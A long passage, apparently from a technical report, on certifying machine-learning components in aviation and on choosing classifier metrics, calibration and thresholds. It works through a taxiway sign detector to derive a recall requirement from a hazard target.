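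That guidance, a concept paper by EASA, introduces learning assurance. Since engineers cannot trace a network's parameters to requirements, they collect evidence about the data, the training and the finished model. They have to check that the labels in the data are right and keep the test data separate from the training data. They test the model in adverse conditions and estimate how much worse it could perform on data it has never seen. After converting the model for the aircraft's hardware, they test it again.

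As in DO-178C, the assurance level determines how strictly each objective applies. Developers must meet some objectives with an independent check, must meet others without one, and may choose whether to meet the rest. EASA also sets more or fewer objectives depending on how the AI shares work with people. Software that picks out information for a pilot has fewer objectives than software that can select and carry out actions.

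In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) extends the same reasoning to AI tools that organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently checks what it produces, but if people rely on its output unchecked, it needs approval at a level that matches the risk. FDA similarly considers model influence together with the consequence of a wrong decision.

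Some of the objectives are hard to meet. Developers have to show, for instance, that they have verified the model across the whole operating domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data in each. If engineers describe the domain with ten conditions, such as distance, rain and the angle of the sun, and divide each into ten bands, they get 10¹⁰ boxes. A million test images could reach at most one box in 10,000. The engineers would have to argue, with evidence, that many of the boxes represent impossible combinations of conditions or that the model behaves similarly in neighbouring ones.

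Industry is writing a joint standard to go with the regulators' rules. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. The severity of a failure again determines which objectives developers must meet and which documents they must produce.

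SAE's first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. SAE and EUROCAE then hoped to publish it in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

### The cruise-level adviser

While the joint standard was being prepared, Collins Aerospace took a neural network through the existing US process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needed a lot of computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose a function at DAL D so that it and the US regulator, the FAA, could work out what evidence to use without exposing flights to much risk.

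The FAA handles unusual designs through issue papers, in which it and the applicant agree how to show that a design meets the rules. Collins first described the network and its operating domain to the FAA. It also explained where the training data came from, how it had trained the network, and which test results showed that the network met its requirements. Although the network was a small part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax its standards. The two sides agreed on a method, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several kinds of equipment approval.

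The case shows that a learned model can get through a process designed for ordinary software, but it is a favourable case because the rules that a neural network is least able to satisfy didn't apply. DO-178C has no objectives at DAL D for code coverage or for testing the low-level requirements.

Collins also had an existing algorithm for the same job. Its engineers could presumably run that algorithm on as many imaginary flights as they liked and check the network's answers against the results. Developers of a sign detector have no such algorithm, so people have to label their images.

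Other developers have aimed one level higher. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown learned models to be compatible with the conventional process up to DAL C for a few applications, including one that classifies runway signs. In a rather promotional article, the aviation news outlet AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking DAL C approval for a camera system that detects other aircraft. As of June 2025, the company had completed two of four audits and expected approval by the end of that year.

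### The ceiling at DAL C

EASA's 2024 guidance rules out learned components at DAL A and B for now, and accepts models that learn from unlabelled data only at DAL D. Ground-based air traffic systems use separate scales, and there EASA also excludes the levels that its own table matches to DAL C. The draft joint standard would allow those levels, but for aircraft it sets the same limit as EASA, and developers may not use it if their hazard analysis gives a level above C.

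A higher risk level usually calls for more rigorous testing, as in the IEC table. But under this guidance, EASA would reject a learned model for any function above DAL C, such as a DAL A flight-control function, even after a billion tests. The agency's reasons are that it has little experience of how the guidance works in practice, and that nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives for the strictest levels.

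Designers of conventional systems can often lower the level required for one part by adding an independent part that guards against its failures. EASA does not yet allow this for the parts inside an AI component. It does recommend a conventional backup that takes over if the model's output looks wrong, but only to cover the risks left when developers cannot fully meet the learning-assurance or explainability objectives. Car makers face no equivalent cut-off, since ISO/PAS 8800 does not ban learned models at any ASIL.

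The best argument against the ceiling is that refusing a system can also lead to deaths. If a learned model would have warned a crew about an obstacle they missed, keeping the model out of the cockpit made that flight more dangerous. EASA may be moving towards this view. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance in June, which covers more kinds of AI and systems that can operate without a person present. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, describes a proposal in the draft to lower the required level by one step for AI that clearly makes flying safer overall. According to the post, the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

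Even so, the ceiling seems right for functions whose failure would crash an aircraft that otherwise flies safely, because the expected benefit is small and the possible loss is enormous. The case for the ceiling is weaker when the alternative is a tired pilot with no warning system.

### Does more rigour mean fewer failures?

The tables and objectives rest on the assumption that stricter methods lead to fewer dangerous failures, but there is little direct evidence for this. John McDermid, a software safety researcher at the University of York, criticised this lack of evidence in a 2001 paper, *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* Two years later, Andy German reported on a British programme that had used analysis tools to look for errors in military aircraft software after its developers had finished testing it. There was no clear difference in anomaly rates between DAL A and DAL B code.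 This makes it harder to justify the extra cost of DAL A, which comes largely from MC/DC and additional independent checks.

German's result is limited because most of the anomalies that such tools find would never cause a failure in flight, and because levels A and B differ by only two objectives in the current standard. Comparing levels A and D would be more informative but hard to interpret, since companies tend to give their most critical software to their most experienced people. Dangerous failures are also so rare at the strict levels that there are few to count.

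Defenders of the standards point to the safety record. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued in 2011 that certification of airliner software appears to work very well, although nobody knows quite why. The reason may be the standards' objectives, or it may be that companies are cautious and change their designs slowly. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, complicate this record but don't quite contradict it. The flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong, and even full code coverage would not have revealed that.

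Engineers at DAL A also have a practical reason to rely on careful development. The safety target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and no company can measure a rate that low before an aircraft enters service.

This defence is weaker for learned models. Aviation's good record comes from ordinary software and methods that suit it, and nobody has a comparable record for checks on training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related concern from the FAA, that the draft joint standard concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the model they deploy. The FAA would rather see requirements for measurable properties, such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. SAE International and EUROCAE, however, describe their approach as performance-based.

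The ceiling makes this dispute easier to settle, because regulators currently allow learned models only at levels where failures are frequent enough to count. The target for a minor failure, at DAL D, is one in 1,000 flight hours, and a modest fleet flies that many hours in a week. A large fleet can fly enough hours to check even the DAL C target of one in 100,000. In its guidance, EASA already expects organisations to monitor their AI systems in service. If they published failure rates alongside the assurance level and the methods used, regulators could find out whether the stricter objectives reduce failures before deciding whether to allow learned models at levels A and B.

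## Choosing and reading confusion-matrix metrics

The AI Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric to providers. The hypothetical sign detector described earlier, tested on 1,000 images, scores 0.890 on accuracy, 0.800 on recall and 0.471 on precision, and all three figures are correct. To choose among these metrics, an analyst has to know which errors each one counts, how its value changes when signs become rarer, and how the developers set the threshold.

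### Six metrics from one table

The detector's confusion matrix contained 80 true positives (TP), 20 false negatives (FN), 90 false positives (FP) and 810 true negatives (TN). Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculate 22 metrics from the same four counts, six of which matter most here.

| Metric | Formula | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 | 0.800 |
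| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 810 / 900 | 0.900 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 170 | 0.471 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 270 | 0.593 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 | 0.850 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 63,000 / 112,690 | 0.559 |

Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and it is usually the most useful of the six metrics when the hazard is a missed sign. One minus recall is the miss rate, here one sign in five. A detector that flags every image has a recall of 1, so an analyst has to read recall together with specificity, the share of empty images that the detector does not flag. Specificity is useful for estimating nuisance alarms. With ten empty images a second, even a specificity of 0.900 means about one false detection every second,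 before any later step filters them.

Precision matters to the person who receives an alert and has to decide whether to believe it. Only 80 of the 170 images that the detector flagged contained a sign, so if each flagged image produced an alert, more than half the alerts would be false. The equivalent metric for unflagged images is the negative predictive value, TN / (TN + FN), which is 810 / 830, or 0.976. About one in 42 unflagged images contained a sign.

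The other three metrics each combine several of these rates. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if the detector finds most signs and most of its alarms are real. It suits searches through large collections, where the number of irrelevant items correctly skipped doesn't matter. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. It gives equal weight to images with and without signs, which helps when comparing test sets that contain different shares of signs. MCC is the correlation between the detector's answers and the right ones. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores about 0. It is high only when recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high, so it is a quick way to check all four at once.

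None of these combined metrics shows which error the detector makes. If recall were 0.9 and specificity 0.8, balanced accuracy would still be 0.850, but the detector would miss half as many signs.

### How prevalence changes the numbers

The true positives make up a share of all cases equal to prevalence × recall, and the true negatives make up a share equal to (1 − prevalence) × specificity. Accuracy is the sum of the two:

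accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity
= 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89.

Accuracy is thus a weighted mean of recall and specificity, and the test set fixes the weights. When positives are rare, almost all the weight falls on specificity. At a prevalence of 1%, a rule that never raises an alarm has a recall of 0, a specificity of 1 and an accuracy of

0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.990.

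Baygin and colleagues compare this rule with a model that finds 80 of the 100 positives among 10,000 cases and has a specificity of 0.95. The model's accuracy is only 0.949, so a developer who went by accuracy would choose the rule, which never raises an alarm. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the model higher, at 0.875 compared with 0.500 for the rule.

Accuracy is a sensible metric when a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking classifiers by accuracy is then the same as ranking them by the total harm from their errors. The two errors are about equally harmful in the photo album, but seldom in a safety function. Yet in the paper's survey of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences.

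Precision changes with prevalence even more than accuracy does:

precision = prevalence × recall / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)].

The detector below always has a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Only the share of images with a sign changes.

| Prevalence | Signs found in 10,000 images | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 500 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
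| 0.1 | 800 | 900 | 0.471 | 0.890 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 990 | 0.075 | 0.899 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 999 | 0.008 | 0.900 |

The last row has the highest accuracy but about 125 false alarms for every sign found. Across the rows, F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016 and MCC from 0.704 to 0.074, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.850.

This matters because developers often fill a test set with far more positives than the system will meet in use, so that they have enough signs to measure recall. The precision they measure on such a set doesn't apply on a taxiway, and an analyst should recalculate it with the prevalence expected there. That corrects only for the difference in prevalence, and as Baygin and colleagues point out, recall and specificity rarely stay fixed in real data when prevalence changes. For example, an airport with fewer signs may also have older signs or different lighting.

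### Choosing the threshold

All of these figures are for one threshold. To compare thresholds, developers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The curve starts at 0 on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at 1 on both, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line between those two points. The sign detector's current threshold is the point with a false alarm rate of 0.1 and a recall of 0.8.

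The area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The area is useful for comparing models before choosing a threshold, and a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect it. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and it doesn't show which threshold to choose.

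The choice of threshold should depend on how bad each error is. Suppose that the engineers judge a missed sign to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and give the false alarm a cost of 1 and the miss a cost of 99. If an image has probability p of containing a sign, flagging it costs (1 − p) × 1 on average, and leaving it alone costs p × 99. Flagging is cheaper when

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss) = 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01.

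Suppose missing a sign has a loss of 99 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If an image has a 2% chance of containing a sign, the expected loss is 1.98 for ignoring it and 0.98 for flagging it, so the detector should flag it. At 0.5%, the expected losses are 0.495 and 0.995, so the detector should not flag it. Many developers use a threshold of 0.5 by default, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

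*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10% for choosing advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians surveyed in different countries gave thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones).

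Such disagreement is the main practical difficulty with the rule. Engineers will argue just as much about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed sign, and the formula can't settle it. They can at least calculate the result at both ends of the plausible range and see whether the decision changes. The rule also treats all false alarms as equally bad, which is doubtful if pilots start to ignore the alert after the tenth one. It treats all misses as equally bad too, although some are far worse than others.

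Once the engineers have agreed on costs, they can compare the detector with two crude alternatives, flagging every image and flagging none. These are the total costs for 10,000 images with the same recall and specificity as before:

| Prevalence | Detector at its present threshold | Flag every image | Flag no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,700 | 9,000 | 99,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,970 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
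| 0.001 | 1,197 | 9,990 | 990 |

The detector is the best of the three only in the middle row. At a prevalence of 0.1 it misses too many signs, and at 0.001 the harm from its false alarms outweighs the benefit of the few signs it finds. A permanent alarm would be useless in a cockpit, which again shows the limits of a fixed penalty per alarm. Part of the problem is the present threshold. If the scores were accurate probabilities for each setting, a threshold of 0.01 would on average do at least as well as either crude rule.

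Clinical researchers make the same comparison with a metric called net benefit. For a threshold t it is

net benefit = TP / cases − (FP / cases) × t / (1 − t).

In the original 1,000 images, with t = 0.01, the detector's net benefit is 0.08 − 0.09 / 99 ≈ 0.079. Flagging everything gives 0.1 − 0.9 / 99 ≈ 0.091, so it is better here too. ADNEX, by contrast, had a higher net benefit than both crude rules at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

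Developers who choose a threshold by a general-purpose metric such as F1 can end up far from the one that minimizes harm from errors. Baygin and colleagues chose thresholds on 2,000 simulated cases and tested them on another 2,000, with a prevalence of 0.1 and each miss weighted as 20 false alarms. The threshold with the best F1 on the first set, 0.568, again had the best F1 of the five tested on the second set, but it missed 22% of the positives and so had the highest weighted error total, 473.5 per 1,000 cases. The threshold with the lowest total on the first set, 0.353, had a total of 279.5 on the second. A threshold of 0.280, chosen to keep recall at 0.95 or above, had a slightly lower total of 274.0.

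With costs of 1 and 20, though, the rule puts the threshold at 1/21, or about 0.048, far below 0.353. The two differ because the scores weren't probabilities. Only about 5% of the test cases that scored between 0.280 and 0.353 were positive.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often positives occur. Of the images it gives a probability of 1%, about one in 100 should contain a sign. The cost rule requires calibration, which a good ROC area doesn't guarantee.

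Baygin and colleagues demonstrated the difference with 5,000 simulated cases with known true probabilities. They made three versions of the same model by halving, keeping or doubling its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. This keeps the cases in the same order, so all three versions had a ROC area of 0.825. They also had the same accuracy, 0.769, at a threshold of 0.5. To measure calibration, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the actual outcomes from the model's log-odds. Its slope should be close to 1. A higher slope means that the model's probabilities are not extreme enough, and a lower one means that they are too extreme. The last column below follows from how they built the versions.

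| Version | ROC area | Calibration slope | True probability when the model reports 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 0.825 | 2.08 | 0.01% |
| Calibrated | 0.825 | 1.04 | 1% |
| Overconfident | 0.825 | 0.52 | 9.1% |

With a threshold of 1%, the overconfident version would not flag cases with up to a 9% chance of being positive. The underconfident version would flag cases with a one in 10,000 chance and overwhelm its users with alarms. An analyst who looked only at the ROC areas would see no difference between the three versions.

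Real models have the same problem. In a study of 894 women, ADNEX separated malignant from benign tumours well, with a ROC area of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues add that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the ROC area, although even women at extreme risk would then be steered away from advanced surgery.

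Developers can check calibration by grouping cases by their reported probability and plotting the share in each group that were positive. If the probabilities don't match those shares, developers can fit a correction on separate data that adjusts the probabilities without reordering the cases. They can also choose the threshold directly, as Baygin and colleagues did, by finding the one with the lowest total penalty for errors on a separate set of cases. Both fixes work only while the prevalence and the kinds of cases stay much the same. A model can also be calibrated on average but give probabilities that are too low for one group, such as signs in low sun, so a separate plot is worth drawing for each condition that the hazard analysis identified.

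Two further metrics score the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that a case is positive, and y is 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Log loss is the mean of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the right answer. Lower is better for both metrics, and the calibrated version had the lowest score on each.

### Many classes and one dangerous confusion

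A model with more than two classes has a larger confusion matrix, and developers usually average the scores for each class. In one example from Baygin and colleagues, a three-class model has an accuracy of 0.890. Its F1 is 0.944 on the largest class and 0.444 on the smallest, which has only 50 of the 1,000 cases. The plain average of the three F1 scores (macro F1) is 0.707, which makes the weak class easier to notice than the average weighted by class size, 0.888.

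With many classes it no longer helps much. Imagine a car that recognises 50 kinds of road sign, tested on 100 images of each. It gets 99 right for 49 of the kinds, but it reads 40 of the No Entry signs as "ahead only". Its accuracy is

(49 × 99 + 60) / 5,000 = 0.982,

compared with 0.990 if it had handled No Entry signs like the rest. The macro average of recall is also 0.982, because the classes are the same size. An error that could send the car head-on into traffic has lowered the score by less than one percentage point.

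The recall for No Entry signs alone, 0.60, would show that the system misclassifies many of them, but not whether those errors are dangerous. Recall would be the same if the car had mistaken those 40 signs for "road closed" and stayed out anyway. To see the difference, the analyst has to look at the individual cells of the matrix. A 50-class matrix has 2,450 error cells, so somebody must use the hazard analysis to decide beforehand which ones matter.

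*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking each class separately as well as overall. When some confusions are worse than others, it suggests expected cost, which multiplies the share of cases in each cell by the cost of that confusion and adds up the results. If the dangerous confusion costs 1,000 and every other error costs 1, the expected cost is about 8 per image, compared with 0.018 if every error costs 1. But expected cost is still an average and will look small if the test set contains few No Entry signs, so a separate limit on the dangerous confusion is safer.

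### The dispute over the best metric

Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman have argued in a series of papers that MCC should be the standard metric for two-class problems. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020), they criticise F1 because it ignores true negatives and depends on which class is positive. The sign detector's F1 is 0.593 if "sign" is the positive class and 0.936 if "no sign" is, but its MCC is 0.559 either way.

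Chicco and Jurman then challenged the ROC AUC, the most popular metric in medicine. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023) describes a model they trained on the records of hepatitis C patients. The model's ROC AUC was 0.781, which many readers would consider good, but its precision was close to zero. Its MCC of 0.135 was a much better indication of the problem.

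Van Calster and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion for clinical models that estimate probabilities. They want a metric to be "proper", meaning that on average no other probabilities score better than the true ones. They also want it to either measure only statistical performance or account correctly for the costs of errors. Of the 32 metrics they assessed, only F1 failed both criteria. Every metric they calculated from a confusion matrix without costs, including MCC, was improper at most of the thresholds a doctor would use.

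Correcting ADNEX's calibration made its accuracy, F1 and MCC worse. The corrected model caught more malignant tumours at the 10% threshold but raised more false alarms. Surgeons who accept nine false alarms per tumour found might welcome that trade-off, but none of the three metrics reflects that preference.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend four measures and plots instead: the ROC area, a calibration plot, net benefit or a similar measure, and a plot of the model's probabilities for each outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps all four. Van Calster and colleagues reject the complaint that the ROC area is misleading for rare conditions. They argue that a disease's rarity, which depends on the population, is separate from the consequences of missing it, which depend on the decision, and that the ROC area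 was never meant to measure those consequences.

*Metrics Reloaded* takes a middle position. The 73 experts behind it, including Van Calster, concluded that the choice of metric should depend on the problem and that developers should normally report several. It makes the area under the ROC curve the default for comparing thresholds and lists MCC as one option for a fixed decision. The debate continues in medicine, where a 2026 guideline for orthopaedic research, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, still calls F1 and MCC particularly important for imbalanced data.

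For safety work, Van Calster and colleagues have the better argument about the consequences of different errors, and Chicco and Jurman concede much of it. They recommend MCC for studies in which both classes matter equally, which is rarely true when one error is a nuisance and the other could kill somebody. By their formula, MCC also approaches zero as positives become very rare, even if recall and specificity don't change, so a low value may only mean that the hazard is uncommon. MCC is still useful as a quick prompt to check recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value, which Chicco and Jurman advise researchers to report anyway.

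Van Calster and colleagues see no basis for demanding a minimum recall, such as 90%, because the threshold needed to reach it could imply an unreasonable trade between misses and false alarms. This argument applies less well to safety engineering than their others do. A doctor can make that trade case by case, but an engineer with a safety target has less freedom because the risk analysis has already capped the rate of dangerous failures. If the model can reach the necessary recall only by raising too many false alarms, the engineer has to improve the model or add another safeguard.

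Flores and colleagues also point out that developers often have to choose a model before anyone has fixed the costs. They propose averaging the cost over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%, with a modified Brier score or log loss. This seems a good way to choose between candidate models, but it is less suitable for approving the finished system, which will run at a particular threshold and needs its error rates measured there.

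An analyst can start from the safety question and work back to the metric:

| Safety question | Metric | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model miss the real thing? | Recall or miss rate | Threshold and specificity |
| How often does it raise an alarm over nothing? | Specificity | Number of negative cases per hour of use |
| Should an operator believe an alarm? | Precision | Prevalence in use |
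| Should an operator rely on silence? | Negative predictive value | Prevalence in use |
| Which model separates the two classes better? | ROC area | The test set, which must be the same for both |
| Can the scores set the threshold? | Calibration plot and slope | Conditions in which they hold |
| Is the model better than flagging everything or nothing? | Expected cost or net benefit | Costs and prevalence |
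| Does it make one particular dangerous confusion? | Rate in that cell of the matrix | Number of test cases of that class |

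## Turning a safety target into a requirement on the model

After choosing recall as the metric, an analyst still has to decide how much recall is enough, and published safety arguments often skip that step. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a safety argument template for automated cars. One of its sample claims limits crashes to 89 per million miles, and another is that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't connect the two numbers, so a reader can't tell whether 87% recall is enough to meet the crash limit.

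Pai derives a minimum recall for the sign detector on a taxiing aircraft from the hazard analysis. The derivation is short enough to check by hand, including its treatment of successive images, which is its weakest point.

### From the hazard to the target

The hazard is that the aircraft approaches a No Entry sign and the crew gets no alert. Because this is classed as a minor failure, it must not happen more than once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree divides that allowance among the possible causes. The flight warning system could malfunction, other hardware could break, or the detector could fail to confirm a sign that is there.

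Engineers normally put only hardware failures into such a tree and control software errors through the development process. Pai includes the detector anyway and, like Braband and Schäbe, treats its errors as random failures.

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same braking system, set the detector's share at 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so halving that figure gives a safety target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

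### The binomial formula

The software confirms a sign when at least 6 of 12 images show a detection, so it misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. Suppose that the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

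Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵,

and the other five terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. That is 5 missed signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows. With p = 0.124 the total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which just uses up the target. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 on the test set, which means a recall of at least 0.9, and treats 0.124 as the limit for the true rate in use.

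If a single image decided whether to sound the alert, a recall of 0.9 would make the system miss 1,000 signs in 10,000. The network would need a recall of 0.9998 to meet the target. The invented detector with a recall of 0.8 would not meet the target even with twelve images, because it would miss about 39 signs in 10,000.

The confirmation rule matters as much as the network. The network could miss up to about 17% of images if the rule required five detections, but only about 8% if it required seven. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead, and chose five detections and a miss rate of up to 19%. Pai's formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for that combination, twice the target.

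### How many test images

A measured miss rate of 0.1 could be luck. To limit that risk, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a measured rate is far from the true one:

number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two rates, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger gap. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The result is

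ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,392.02,

so the engineers need 26,393 images. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112. At that rate the binomial formula gives about 1 missed sign in 10,000, which is still only half the target.

The bound is pessimistic because it holds for any data distribution. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would cut the number of images needed to about 6,800. With either method, halving the tolerance quadruples that number.

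Each of these images must show a sign, come from the conditions of use, and be independent of the others. At ten images a second, a camera could film 26,393 in 44 minutes, but neighbouring frames of the same sign hardly count as separate tests. If the engineers can count only one image per approach, they need 26,393 approaches. Testing the target directly would not take many more, since about 34,500 approaches without a missed sign would support it at the same δ, without the binomial formula.

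### When the images fail together

The twelve images show the same sign in the same light, taken through the same lens in just over a second, so a network that misses a faded sign in one image will probably miss it in the next.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a detector that lost a distant car for three successive time steps after detecting it steadily, probably because black surfaces absorb laser light. Software that follows objects over time usually assumes that such misses are independent. They calculate that with a miss rate of 5%, three misses in a row would lower the software's estimate that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. When they allowed for objects that stay undetectable for a while, the estimate was 0.875. (The change improved their overall tracking scores only slightly.)

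How much this matters for the sign detector depends on how the misses cluster. In every row below, the network misses 10% of images overall, so its recall is 0.9.

| How the misses are spread | Missed signs in 10,000 | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the same rate on every approach | 0.5 | One quarter |
| Miss rate of 0.02 on half the approaches and 0.18 on the rest | 10 | 5 times |
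| 1% of signs never detected, the rest missed in 9.1% of images | 100 | 50 times |
| All 12 images succeed or fail together | 1,000 | 500 times |

The last row is an extreme case, but low sun could easily produce the second row, and a few dirty or unusual signs could produce the third. The target allows at most one sign in 5,000 that the network never detects, however well it does on the others. A defect that rare would change recall by 0.0002, too little for a test with a tolerance of 0.012 to reveal.

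The formula also seems to make strict targets too easy to meet. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar system and suggests that on an aircraft that taxis itself, the function could be DAL B or even DAL A. The maximum failure rate for DAL B is 10,000 times lower than for a minor failure. If the detector's target shrank in proportion, to 2 × 10⁻⁸, the formula would require a miss rate of about 0.031 instead of 0.124. It is hard to believe that raising recall from 0.876 to 0.969 could make missed signs 10,000 times rarer. Among other things, signs that the network consistently misses would have to make up fewer than one in 50 million.

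Requirements on consecutive misses lead to the same problem. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. Its software loses track of the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent at a rate of 0.1, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴, which engineers should not accept as an estimate of the risk.

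Salay and colleagues suggest using a different formula for each cause of error. In their example, a car misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. They consider it reasonable to treat the errors as independent if rain or snow causes them, but a reflective surface on the other vehicle would disturb every image. Engineers calculate the risk separately for each condition and weight the results by how often each occurs. For the sign detector, this would correct the second row of the table if the engineers knew that low sun was the cause. It would help with the third row only if they also knew what made those signs undetectable.

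### Setting requirements and verifying them

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says the binomial model is for specifying requirements, not verifying them. Engineers still have to test the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences of images. They must check, among other requirements, that it meets the target of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

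This is a good answer as far as the target is concerned. If the engineers show on real approaches that the system meets the target, how they arrived at a recall of 0.9 doesn't matter. But then the direct test supports the safety claim, and the recall figure adds little.

Requirements based on random misses don't necessarily describe the worst tolerable case, although Pai argues that they do because random misses lie between perfect detection and failure on every image. Clustered misses can also lie between those extremes and be worse than random ones. In the table, they break the target at the same recall.

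A recall of 0.9 isn't necessary either. Suppose that on every approach the sign is too small to detect in the first five images, and the network then detects it in the remaining seven. Recall is 0.58, yet the system confirms every sign. An engineer who enforced the recall requirement would reject this network and might accept one that misses 1% of signs in every image.

The recall requirement is still useful during development because the people training the network can check it on single images long before there is an aircraft to test. A network that falls well short probably needs more work. They should also look at which signs the network misses and at what range, since misses at long range may be harmless but misses on a particular kind of sign are not.

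### False alarms and unusual inputs

The derivation covers only approaches where a sign is present. Pai notes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. Pai also assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign.

The confirmation rule also affects false alerts. The invented detector has a specificity of 0.9. At ten images a second, ten minutes of taxiing with no sign in view gives 500 separate runs of twelve images. If false detections were independent, the six-detection rule would cause about 0.27 false alerts in that time, or one every 37 minutes. Relaxing the rule to five detections would make missed signs rarer but raise the number of false alerts to 2.2.

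False detections also persist from one image to the next. Motro and Ghosh show a detector reporting a vehicle at the roadside over several time steps, apparently because of a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. The sign detector could similarly mistake a red and white advertisement beside a taxiway for a sign in all twelve images.

Pai also leaves out robustness, which is how well the network handles disturbed or abnormal inputs, and assumes a working, correctly calibrated camera and error-free data transmission. Pai proposes that later work count robustness failures within the same limit of 0.124. If dirt on the lens and similar disturbances accounted for 0.04 of that, the network's miss rate from all other causes could be at most 0.084, so a measured miss rate of 0.1 would be too high.

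### Safety as performance at a threshold

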